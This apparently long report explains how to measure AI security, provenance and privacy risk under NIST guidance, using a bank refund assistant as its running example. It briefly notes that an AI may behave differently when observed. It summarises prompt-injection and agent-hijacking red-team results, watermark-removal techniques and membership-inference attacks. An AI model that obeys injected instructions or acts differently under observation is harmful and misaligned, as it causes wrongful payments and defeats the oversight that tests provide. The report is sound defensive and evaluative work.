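| MS-2.7-004 | Identify metrics that reflect how effective security measures are, such as unauthorised access attempts, bypasses and extractions | Percentage of staged attacks that each safeguard stops |
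| MS-2.7-005 | Measure the reliability of content authentication methods, including false positives and false negatives | Share of forged receipts caught, and of genuine ones wrongly flagged |
| MS-2.7-006 | Measure the rate at which staff carry out recommendations from security checks and incidents, and how quickly the system improves | Percentage of last quarter's fixes now in place |
| MS-2.7-007 | Red-team the system against prompt injection, data poisoning, membership inference, model extraction and other attacks, and against abuse to attack others | Send malicious emails and count the wrongful refunds |
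| MS-2.7-008 | Verify that fine-tuning does not compromise safety and security controls | Repeat the malicious emails after further training |
| MS-2.7-009 | Regularly verify that security measures remain effective and uncompromised | Try a $201 refund every week |

Three of the nine actions (002, 003 and 005) are mainly about provenance, which matters more to a news agency or a social network than to a bank worried mainly about emails with hidden instructions. Prompt injection appears only in 007, as one item in a list of threats to red-team, although the results of such red-teaming later became the most widely discussed numbers in AI security.

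NIST's examples under 004 include the number of unauthorised access attempts, which mostly reflects how active attackers are and how well the bank detects them. If the count doubles after the bank installs better monitoring, its security has probably improved. The proportion of attempts that succeed is more useful, and the bank can measure it with staged attacks.

Fine-tuning, the subject of 008, means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Suppose the bank fine-tunes its assistant on old correspondence to make the replies sound more like the bank. Before the change, 12 of 400 malicious emails (3%) produced a refund, and afterwards 18 of 400 (4.5%) did. That is a rise of half, but a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in four even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. The testers would need about 2,500 emails in each run to have an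 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 3% to 4.5%. A bank that tested 400 and found "no significant change" could therefore mark MS-2.7-008 as complete with little evidence that fine-tuning had not made the assistant easier to attack.

NIST partly anticipated this problem. It suggests estimating the error in each metric and demonstrating that the metric captures the intended concept (MS-2.13-001). It also warns against extrapolating from narrow or anecdotal tests, such as a model's score on a professional exam for humans (MS-2.5-001). However, the profile gives no sample sizes, and someone who reads only the security actions could miss both recommendations.

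### What information integrity means

NIST took its definition of information integrity from a 2022 White House research roadmap. The term covers the range of information in society and how people create, exchange and consume it. High-integrity information "distinguishes fact from fiction, opinion, and inference", acknowledges uncertainty, and makes clear how thoroughly it has been vetted. A reader can trace it to its source, verify it, see who has handled it, and judge when it will go out of date. In information security, by contrast, "integrity" means that nobody alters data without authority.

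Confabulation is narrower and occurs when a model confidently produces something false, contradicts its earlier output, or departs from the material in its prompt. These errors occur because language models predict a likely next word, which is often but not always the true one. Many people call these errors hallucinations, but some commenters on the profile objected that the word attributes human qualities to a machine.

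A few cases at the bank show the difference:

- The assistant tells a customer that she has 90 days to claim a refund when the limit is 60. This is confabulation. If she repeats it on a consumer forum, it also becomes a problem of information integrity.
- A fraudster uses an image generator to make a receipt for a purchase that never happened. The generator did exactly what he wanted, so nothing was confabulated, but the receipt is a forgery.
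- A customer sends a real photograph of a broken television that belongs to her neighbour. No AI was involved, and a perfect detector of AI images would pass it.
- The assistant states the refund limit correctly but gives no source or date. The answer is true, but the customer has no way to check it or to know when it expires.

The distinction matters because the bank can reduce confabulation by changing its own system, but it has no control over a fraudster's image generator and can only examine the images he sends. Such images can also do damage well beyond one bank. NIST cites a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon that spread online in 2023 and briefly caused the stock market to fall.

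### Watermarks and how well they survive

NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4, 2024) is the starting point for measurement. It surveys technical methods for establishing where digital content came from, based on published research. NIST released a draft in April 2024, took comments from companies and trade associations, and published the final version that November. NIST cautioned that researchers had not fully examined how well many of the methods work, and that most might be years away from widespread use on mobile devices.

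A digital watermark is information embedded in the content itself. It can be overt, such as a logo across a stock photograph, or covert, made of changes too small for people to notice but which a detector can find. NIST lists the qualities that make a watermark useful, and most of them suggest a measurement. The detector should rarely miss a watermark or report one that isn't there. The watermark should survive ordinary handling, such as compression, cropping or light paraphrasing, and resist deliberate removal and forgery. It should not make the content noticeably worse.

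For example, in one well-known method for text, the software uses a pseudo-random calculation to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list before the model picks each word, then nudges the model towards green words. Readers don't notice this, but a detector that can reproduce the lists counts the green words.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green each time. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 will be green by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the nudge raises the count to 140, that is more than five standard deviations above average, and an unmarked text would score that high less than once in ten million times. A bank assistant's replies are often as short as 20 words. At that length, the same 70% share is only 14 green words, which an unmarked text would reach about once in 17 times.

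Editing weakens the mark similarly. If someone rewrites half of the 200 words and the new ones are green only by chance, the expected count falls from 140 to 120. About three in a thousand ordinary texts reach that count. Most detectors would still flag the edited text as suspicious, but a company that scans a million genuine texts at that threshold would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them. A survival rate therefore means little without the amount of editing, the length of the text and the false-positive rate.

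Text watermarking has a further limit that better engineering cannot remove. When only one answer is reasonable, the model has no choice of words to hide a watermark in. NIST gives the example of continuing "1 + 1 =". A sentence like "Your balance is $412.60" leaves almost as little choice. Text that can be worded in more ways is easier to watermark, but it is also easier to paraphrase in a way that removes the watermark.

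Images have more room for a watermark, but NIST collected discouraging results on deliberate removal. One team trained an AI system on watermarked images, and it learned to remove the watermark without any information about the watermarking scheme. Other researchers added enough random noise to an image to destroy the watermark, then used software to remove the noise. They proved mathematically that this works against any watermark that makes only small changes to the pixels of an existing image, and several experiments confirmed it.

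The proof does not cover methods such as the "tree ring" watermark, which builds a pattern into the random noise from which an image generator starts, so that no unmarked original exists. Even so, experimenters removed tree-ring marks when they had enough access to the detector or a large collection of marked images. Making a detector public is therefore more useful to honest people but also gives attackers something to practise against.

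A bank should therefore ask a vendor what share of its "AI-generated" marks survive ordinary handling, what share survive a determined attack, and what access the attacker had. It should also ask about forgery, because someone who can add a false mark to a genuine photograph can discredit real evidence.

### Provenance data

Metadata attached to a file can also record its history. A camera might record when and where it took a picture, and an editing program might add what it changed. A cryptographic signature lets the recipient check who made the record and whether anyone has altered it since. Metadata can hold much more detail than most watermarks, but it is easier to lose as a file passes between platforms. NIST suggests using both, so that a durable watermark remains when the metadata is lost.

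Two quantities are worth measuring: the share of files that still have valid provenance data when they reach the bank, and the share of those records that are true. The first could be very low for innocent reasons, so the bank should not treat a missing record as a sign of fraud. The second depends on who signs. A valid signature on the photograph of the neighbour's television would prove which camera took it, but the claim would still be false. NIST warns that such technical checks can create a false sense of trust when someone takes legitimate content out of context.

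### Detectors and rare forgeries

Without a watermark or metadata, a detector has to look for other traces of AI generation. Vendors usually report what share of synthetic items the detector catches and what share of genuine items it wrongly flags. NIST suggests evaluating these rates in MS-2.7-005, but they are not enough to determine how likely a flagged item is to be synthetic.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones. If the bank runs it on 10,000 photographs of receipts, 1% of which are synthetic, the detector will flag 95 of the 100 synthetic receipts and 198 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Only 95 of the 293 alarms, about 32%, will be correct, so about two-thirds of the flagged customers will have done nothing wrong.

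In general, if *s* is the share of synthetic items caught, *f* the share of genuine items wrongly flagged and *p* the share of all items that are synthetic, the proportion of alarms that are correct is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The same detector gives very different results as *p* changes:

| Synthetic share of 100,000 items | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
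| 0.1% | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| 1% | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 1,800 | 84% |

Catching more forgeries would barely help, because even if the detector caught all of them, only 34% of its alarms would be correct when 1% of items are synthetic. To make nine alarms in ten correct, the bank would have to cut the false-positive rate from 2% to about 0.1%. Vendors' test sets are often half synthetic, and on such a set 98% of this detector's alarms would be correct. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The detector is 98% accurate on the bank's receipts, but a program that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate.

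The detector is still useful because only 5 of the 9,707 receipts it passes are synthetic, and staff can check 293 receipts much more easily than 10,000. But the detector should not refuse refunds by itself. A second detector with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms to about 96% if the bank acted only when both raised an alarm and their mistakes were unrelated. Their mistakes would probably be related, since both are likely to get the same blurred photographs wrong. Asking the shop for its own record of the sale is a better second check. NIST likewise recommends layers of different safeguards where accuracy matters most.

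This assumes that the published rates hold for the forgeries the bank receives. A fraudster who can buy the same detector will keep altering his receipt until it passes. Developers can also tune their products to a public test without meaning to cheat. Keeping the test items secret helps prevent such tuning, and in July 2026 NIST launched a testbed programme that evaluates models on sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Secret test items don't stop a fraudster from adapting, so the bank needs to keep measuring the detector's performance after buying it.

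### Checking answers against sources

The accuracy of the assistant's own answers is easier to measure, because the bank knows its refund policy. In the profile, NIST suggests comparing a system's output with known correct answers (MP-2.3-001), documenting fact-checking techniques (MP-2.3-003), and verifying the output's sources and citations before and after launch (MS-2.5-003). NIST tags the first two with information integrity and the last with confabulation, so a bank that filters the profile's suggestions by only one of these risks will miss some of the tests it needs.

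A tester can split each answer into separate claims and mark each one as supported by the policy, contradicted by it, or absent from it. Where the assistant cites a document, the tester checks that the document exists, supports the claim and is still in force. The error rate depends heavily on whether the tester counts claims or answers. If 2% of claims are wrong and a typical answer contains eight claims, about 15% of answers contain at least one error, assuming the errors are independent. A vendor could then advertise 98% accuracy even though about one answer in seven could mislead a customer.

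Small tests can also make the system look more accurate than it is. If testers find no errors in 300 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 wrong answers a day for an assistant that sends 10,000 a day. The bank should also count how often the assistant declines to answer, because an assistant that always declined would make no errors.

An answer that matches its source perfectly can still be wrong if the policy document is out of date or a fraudster has slipped a false one into the files the assistant searches. Testing accuracy therefore also means testing provenance and security, and NIST suggests verifying the origin of the data a system relies on (MS-2.5-005).

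### The instruction to revise the framework

The political dispute over information integrity began with the word "misinformation". In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST revise the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The wording appears in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

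The instruction appears in a part of the plan about free speech and American values. The administration argued that people will increasingly learn, work and follow the news through AI, that government policy must not interfere with free expression, and that AI bought by the federal government should reflect objective truth "rather than social engineering agendas". When a government agency tells companies to manage "misinformation", somebody has to decide what is false, and it is reasonable to worry that cautious companies may suppress lawful opinions on contested political questions. Even a voluntary framework can have this effect when legislators and customers refer to it.

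Others doubted the claim of bias or worried about the consequences. *Trump’s Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the aim as combating "perceived" ideological bias. Arnold & Porter's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) warned that companies that had relied on the AI RMF may have to supplement it to stay protected against the risks that NIST removes from it. Without the references, a bank's assistant can still misstate the refund policy, and a lending model that treats some groups worse can still break fair-lending law.

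According to Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, the same plan still recognises that malicious deepfakes threaten individuals and the courts, where someone could use fabricated evidence. Most of the measures described above are also less disputed, because testers can establish whether a receipt is forged, whether a watermark survived cropping or whether an answer matches the refund policy without making political judgements. Actions such as MS-1.1-002, in which NIST suggests tools to identify "patterns associated with misinformation", are harder to test this way because the result depends on who labels the examples.

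The scope of the instruction is less clear. It names the AI RMF but not the Generative AI Profile, which discusses misinformation much more extensively. President Trump had already rescinded the order under which NIST wrote the profile, but NIST still listed the profile on its website in June 2026. The plan also does not specify whether removing references to climate change means removing MEASURE 2.12, on environmental impact, or only changing some words.

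NIST does not appear to have published a revised AI RMF by December 2026. In June its main page for the framework still offered version 1.0 for download, with a notice that it "is being revised", and in August NIST's web edition still carried a similar notice. An October ExecutiveGov article on NIST's AI work covers the testbed and a draft guide to using generative AI in cybersecurity reporting, but no new framework. Meanwhile, NIST has continued to build on the existing framework, releasing a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile in April 2026.

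NIST has not published an "AI RMF 2.0", though many websites describe one, sometimes with its supposed new requirements. A bank that refers to the framework in a contract or policy should give the version number and keep a copy of the text it used. If NIST renumbers the subcategories in its revision, identifiers such as MS-2.7-007 will no longer match the right subcategories, and the profile and every mapping to it will need correcting.

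## 2025 and 2026: testing how well AI systems resist attack

In the Generative AI Profile, NIST suggests red-teaming AI systems against prompt injection, but it doesn't explain how to build such a test or interpret the result. Since January 2025, government researchers and Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI systems, have published tests large enough to show how much the result depends on the test's design. Most of this work concerns indirect prompt injection, which researchers also call agent hijacking when the model can act on the hidden instructions.

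### Designing a test

Testers begin with a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what he can see and change, and what he wants. For the refund assistant, he might be a stranger who can email the bank in a customer's name, has never seen the assistant's instructions and wants $195 sent to his own card. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest whose attackers were in a much stronger position. They could read the whole conversation up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take, although they controlled only one piece of text and the agent had only one turn to respond. A real fraudster would have to discover most of this himself, but it still makes sense for a bank to test against the stronger attacker, because a former employee might know all of it.

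The testers then need a set of attacks. A public collection is easy to get and lets the bank compare its result with other people's, but the model's developer may have trained the model to resist those attacks. Writing new ones takes time and skill. The bank should count distinct wordings separately from the total number of emails, since testing with 1,000 copies of one email reveals much less than testing with 1,000 different emails.

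The definition of a successful attack can change the measured success rate by a factor of two. In most of their scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. Software checked the action, and an automated judge scored the reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but the judge found no hint of it in only about 53% of those replies, so the published rate is 8.5%. A bank loses the money whether or not the assistant mentions the payment, so 16% would be the more relevant figure for its losses. The 8.5% figure is more relevant to how long a fraud can continue before a customer notices.

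Testers also have to decide how many times to try each attack. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same attack may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Finally, testers decide whether the attacker may study each refusal and rewrite the attack. Defences that stop every attack in a fixed set often fail against attackers who adapt to them.

The bank should send ordinary refund requests through the same test, because an assistant that refuses everyone has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

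### From a count to a rate

Suppose the vendor replaces the bank's model, the testers send the new one 1,000 malicious emails, and 12 of them produce a refund. The attack success rate is 1.2%. Another 1,000 emails of the same kind would probably give a slightly different count. The Wilson interval, a standard calculation, gives a 95% range of about 0.7% to 2.1% for the true rate.

A fraudster cares more about succeeding at least once. If each try has probability *p* of success and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

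1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

At 1.2%, 100 emails give him a chance of about 70%. The table also shows the two ends of the range.

| True rate per email | 10 emails | 100 emails | 500 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 7% | 50% | 97% |
| 1.2% | 11% | 70% | 99.8% |
| 2.1% | 19% | 88% | Over 99.9% |

As with errors in the assistant's answers, 300 tries without a success cannot rule out a true success rate of about 1%. At that rate, a fraudster who sent 100 emails would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 tries without a success.

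All of this assumes that the tries are independent, which is often wrong. Suppose the bank's 1,000 emails used 100 wordings, ten times each, and all 12 successes came from two wordings that worked six times out of ten. A fraudster who picks one of the 100 wordings at random and sends it 100 times has only about a 2% chance of getting a refund. If he picks a wording at random for each email, his chance is about 70%, as before. Once he finds a wording that works, his next email has a 60% chance of success, 50 times the rate the bank measured.

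The range of 0.7% to 2.1% would also be too narrow, because the bank tested only 100 wordings and found two that worked. The share of working wordings could plausibly be from about 0.6% to 7%. A test report should therefore give the number of distinct attacks and the success rate of the best one, as well as the average.

### The hijacking test of January 2025

On 17 January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, published a clear demonstration that an attack's success rate depends on the attacker. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model.

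CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* used AgentDojo, a public test built at ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, Slack and a bank. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent comes across text meant to make it do something else. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the models most resistant to such attacks.

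The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and red-teamers from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the workspace tasks and measured them on tasks they had held back, so that they could not tailor an attack to the test. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, including the bank, although the researchers had not designed them for those settings.

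Both measurements used the same model. A bank that bought it based on the 11% figure would have underestimated its exposure to a skilled attacker by a factor of seven.

CAISI also measured five attack tasks separately. These included sending a harmless email to a stranger, running a malicious program, and stealing and deleting a user's five largest files and demanding a ransom. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but both the success rate and the damage varied widely by task. If a bank's assistant often sends harmless emails to strangers and occasionally empties an account, the average success rate greatly understates the risk to the bank.

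When the researchers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance of succeeding on each independent try, three tries would have raised the average to 92%, and 25 would have made success almost certain. Some attacks must therefore have failed nearly every time, while others worked reliably. Repeating the same email would help a fraudster less than independent tries would, though changing it each time may help more.

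### Two public competitions

CAISI's researchers tested one model with a small team. Competitions bring in many more attackers, who have a financial reason to keep trying. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest on Gray Swan's website, whose sponsors included UK AISI and several AI companies. Dziemian and colleagues analysed a later three-week contest limited to indirect injection.

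| | March and April 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |

In both contests, attackers beat every model at least once. The rules, scenarios and participants differed, so the similar figures in the last row don't mean that the two groups of models were equally secure.

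The published rates also depend on what the researchers divide by. The 2025 paper gives an overall rate of 12.7%, much higher than 3.4%, probably because it divides by user sessions, in which one participant could try many times. In the later contest, participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, and dividing by submissions would have given a rate of 12.8%, compared with 3.2% when dividing by all attempts. A vendor could accurately quote either rate, so a buyer who didn't know which one it was could be wrong by a factor of four.

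In the earlier contest, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, while direct attacks, typed into the chat, succeeded 5.7% of the time. The gap was wider for forbidden actions such as an unauthorised payment, at 36.8% against 4.2%. This is not a controlled comparison, because participants chose their own methods and targets. Even so, a bank that tests only the refund assistant's chat window is probably testing the part that is harder to attack.

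The organisers then selected 4,700 attacks from that contest and ran them against 19 models, including two that were not in the contest. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, the rate for most models was close to 100%. The rates are high partly because every attack had already worked against some model. They are a better guide to how models respond once a working attack is public than to how hard it is to invent one.

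In the later contest, the attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted for Claude Opus 4.5 and in all 37 for Gemini. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, rather than levelling off as they would have if attackers had been running out of ideas. Even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

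Model capability was a poor guide to security, so a bank can't assume that the most capable model is also the most secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, both score about 85% on a difficult science exam, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across the 13 models, the more capable ones were slightly harder to attack, but with so few models the difference could easily be due to chance.

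Dziemian and colleagues report narrow margins of error for some of these results. For tool-using agents such as the refund assistant, the overall rate was 4.82%, with a 95% range of 4.68% to 4.96%. This range covers only random variation in the results, not the much larger uncertainty about who took part. A small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence, so a different few hundred people might have produced a noticeably different figure.

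The researchers also tried each successful attack on other models. The 44 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A bank that rents a weaker model should therefore test it with attacks that worked on stronger ones. It also shouldn't rely on a second vendor's model as an independent check, because the same malicious email may work on both.

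Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because real attackers would know less about the conversation. That is reasonable with respect to what attackers know, but three weeks and $40,000 do not set an upper bound on their effort. An organised gang targeting a bank might spend much longer.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Gray Swan has continued the contest, holding six rounds by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The scenarios include data theft and unintended payments. Reflection, which developed Beam, has also entered it in a public contest that pays people to attack agents running in software that companies use. Such tests should resemble the bank's situation more closely than a simulated inbox does.

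### NIST's TEVV-Athlon

A bank has to make so many choices in designing a test that it could easily run a careful test of the wrong thing. In August 2026 NIST released a draft method for designing evaluations, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2), and invited comments until 6 October. NIST describes the method as adaptable to any AI system, from simple statistical models to agents. The name combines TEVV with the idea of a multi-event athletic contest.

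An organisation builds its own "TEVV-Athlon" from "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. At the bank, an Event might be a staged night of malicious emails, a Tool might be the software that reads the payment log, and a Block might be the assistant's resistance to hidden instructions. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) names the four stages, which might go as follows for the refund assistant.

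1. **Articulate and organise.** The bank decides what it needs to know, such as whether strangers' emails could cost it more than $10,000 a day, and plans the evaluation around that.
2. **Define and construct.** Staff define a wrongful refund, choose the threat model and measures, and write the emails.
3. **Apply and measure.** They run the tests and record the results, including the assistant's handling of honest requests.
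4. **Synthesise and interrogate.** They combine the results, look for weaknesses in their own evidence, and tell managers what it can support.

NIST's 2025 outline for a proposed testing standard had also started with an organisation's objectives, which determine its requirements and then its test methods. This order prevents a bank from choosing a convenient benchmark first and deciding afterwards what the score means.

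The draft also warns about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. If the bank gave its 1,000 test emails to the vendor, the vendor could train the model on them and pass the test even if a fraudster's new email still worked.

Marks, who has worked for years in technology risk assessment, wants compliance staff to ask what a test proved, and especially what it left out, instead of whether the system passed. He considers the draft's flexibility a strength. But, as with the AI RMF, two banks that each use it well may produce results that nobody can compare. A bank choosing between vendors also needs a common test with the same attackers and the same definition of success, which the competitions provide.

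### Monitoring after launch

Even a well-designed test measures the system before customers and fraudsters have used it. CAISI therefore held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers on monitoring AI systems in use. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026), sorts monitoring into six categories. The last column of the table suggests what each might mean for the bank.

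| Category | Question | For the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of refunds that staff later reverse |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Response time and outages |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | How often customers misunderstand its answers |
| Security | Can the system withstand attacks and misuse? | Wrongful refunds that follow an incoming email |
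| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant rules? | Refunds that broke the bank's own policy |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of customers wait longer for refunds |

The publication lists problems but does not recommend a method. Practitioners told CAISI that they lacked trusted standards, and one said it is often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how". The workshop evidence comes from notes of what invited specialists chose to raise, so it shows their concerns but is a poor guide to how common each problem is.

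Many of the difficulties apply to every category. People cannot review a busy system's records quickly enough, the records may contain private information, and companies have little incentive to tell others about failures. Rao and colleagues found only one barrier specific to security, which is that an AI system may behave differently when observed. For a bank, the shared problems are probably more pressing.

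They also list unanswered questions, including how often to monitor and which measures used before launch still work afterwards. The attack success rate is hard to use after launch, because the bank doesn't know how many malicious emails arrived or how many succeeded.

The bank can partly solve this by continuing to send staged attacks to the live assistant from accounts it controls. This gives it a true rate again, but only for attacks its own staff have thought of. It can also check a random sample of real refunds by hand. If it pays 10,000 refunds a week and finds nothing wrong in a sample of 200, the true share of wrongful refunds could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 150 refunds a week worth up to $30,000. Customer complaints would add information about cases both methods miss.

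### Whether a measured rate is enough

People disagree about whether a bank can set controls using only a measured rate such as 1.2%. Some think it can. Suppose the assistant reads 5,000 emails a day and 1% of them are malicious. At 1.2%, those 50 attacks would cause an average of 0.6 wrongful refunds a day, costing at most $120. At 2.1%, the top of the range, the cost would be about $210. The bank could compare this with the cost of having staff approve every refund, as it does with other kinds of fraud, and might sensibly let the assistant continue. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* makes the more modest claim that comparing models under attack can help users understand each model's risks before choosing one.

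The opposing view is that no test can bound what a determined attacker will achieve, so only limits on the system's permissions count. An attacker can look for a wording that works far more often than the 1.2% in the bank's calculation, and then send many more than 50 emails. If he sends 4,000 in a night at the measured rate, the bank pays about 48 wrongful refunds, or $9,600. If his wording works 81% of the time, as the best new attack did in CAISI's test, the bank pays 3,240 refunds, or $648,000. A daily ceiling of $10,000 in the payment software would limit the loss in both cases. Dziemian and colleagues also argue for defences outside the model, which restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text from controlling their actions.

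Those who rely on the rate can reply that permissions have drawbacks too. The assistant must be able to pay refunds to be useful, and a ceiling applies equally to honest and wrongful ones. The ceiling limits each day's losses, but it can't be used to predict how often they will reach that limit. An attacker who reached the $10,000 ceiling every day would cost the bank $3.65 million in a year and use up the money meant for honest customers, who would have to wait for their refunds. Since published rates differ by a factor of 17 between models, a bank that ignored them could easily choose a model that reaches its ceiling far more often.

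Opponents reply that these are good reasons to measure, but not to give the assistant more authority because it scored well. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but 300 failed attacks leave considerable doubt about whether the system is secure. The attack success rate may also rise overnight when someone publishes a new attack, while a limit on the assistant's authority stays in place until a person changes it.

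The disagreement depends largely on whether the bank could bear the worst loss that the assistant's permissions allow. If it could, the measured rate is useful for choosing a model, deciding how many refunds staff should check and noticing when an update has made things worse. If it couldn't, a low rate doesn't justify leaving the permissions unchanged, because CAISI's test showed that new attacks can quickly make such a rate obsolete. The bank should therefore first limit the permissions so that it could bear the worst loss, then use the rate to make decisions within that limit.

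This works well for refunds because the bank can count the loss in dollars and often recover some of it. It works less well for account records. Least privilege can limit the assistant to one customer's file at a time, but the bank can't take the information back once a fraudster has it.

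## 2025 and 2026: measuring privacy risk

A bank cannot take back leaked account records, so it needs to find out before launch how its AI assistant might leak them. NIST's Generative AI Profile suggests three actions for MEASURE 2.10, the subcategory on privacy risk, compared with nine for security and resilience. Only one of the three, MS-2.10-001, is a privacy test. In it, red-teamers check whether the system outputs its training data, lets an attacker work out whose information was in that data, or reveals confidential or personal information, including people's locations. MS-2.10-002 is to ask users what they expect from content provenance, and MS-2.10-003 is to verify that the training data contains no duplicates.

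NIST tagged none of these actions with "data privacy", so a bank that filters the profile by that risk will miss all three.

NIST adds measures for tables of personal data in the Playbook. One of them, l-diversity, addresses a weakness in k-anonymity. Suppose five customers in a published table share an age band and postcode, so that nobody can tell them apart, but all five are in default. Anyone who knows the age and postcode of one of them then knows that she is in default. l-diversity requires each such group to contain at least *l* different values of the sensitive detail. The measure applies only to tables, so a model trained on letters needs other tests.

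| Question | Usual name | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker tell whether a person's record was in the training data? | Membership inference | Share of members identified at a fixed, very low false-positive rate |
| Can an attacker draw training text out of the model? | Extraction | Share of tested passages that the model completes word for word |
| Does the running system reveal data that it can reach? | Leakage | Share of attempts that expose data to someone with no right to it, and the number of people affected |

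NIST also has a voluntary Privacy Framework, which covers privacy risk across a whole organisation. Version 1.0 dates from January 2020. In April 2025 NIST released a draft of version 1.1 and planned to finish it that year. According to JD Supra's *NIST Updates Its Privacy Framework to Address AI* (2025), the draft covers AI risks that no leakage test would detect, such as biased AI-assisted decisions and deepfakes that infringe a person's rights to their own likeness. Early the next year, NIST (2026) still described the final text as "coming soon", so version 1.0 still appears to be current.

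### Membership inference

Suppose the bank fine-tunes its assistant on letters from customers in default. An attacker who can tell that a customer's letter was in the training set then knows that the customer was in default. Competitors may also be interested in such attacks, since IBM's *Membership inference attack risk for AI* (2025) notes that they can reveal how a company trained its model.

The simplest attack measures how predictable a text is to the model. Text from the training data is usually a little more predictable than similar new text, so the attacker guesses that a text with a high score is a "member" of that data. The attack is less reliable for conventional text, such as a polite letter, which is predictable whether or not it was in the training data.

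A stronger attack, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), corrects for this with reference models. The attacker trains several models on data that include the letter and several on data that don't, to learn how predictable the letter is in each case. He then scores the letter on the bank's model and judges which group the score fits better.

The usual summary of an attack's performance is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect attack 1. Like average accuracy, it can hide serious harm to a few people. Imagine two attacks on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members:

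- Attack A recognises ten members with certainty and tosses a coin for everyone else. Its accuracy is 50.25%.
- Attack B answers "member" for 55% of the members and 45% of the non-members. Its accuracy is 55%.

Attack B is more accurate, but its verdict on any one person is very weak evidence, whereas attack A has exposed ten people. The true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate correctly ranks A above B. It is the share of members that an attack catches when it may wrongly flag almost nobody. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, A catches about 1.1% of members and B about 0.12%.

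This measure needs a large test. With 1,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means one person is wrongly identified as a member. Even with 10,000, it means only ten people, and that count is consistent with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

Recent results suggest that membership inference against language models is possible but usually weak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) ran LiRA on models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, training the reference models on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. The attack succeeded, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. They describe weaker attacks, which don't use reference models, as brittle, with a success rate close to arbitrary.

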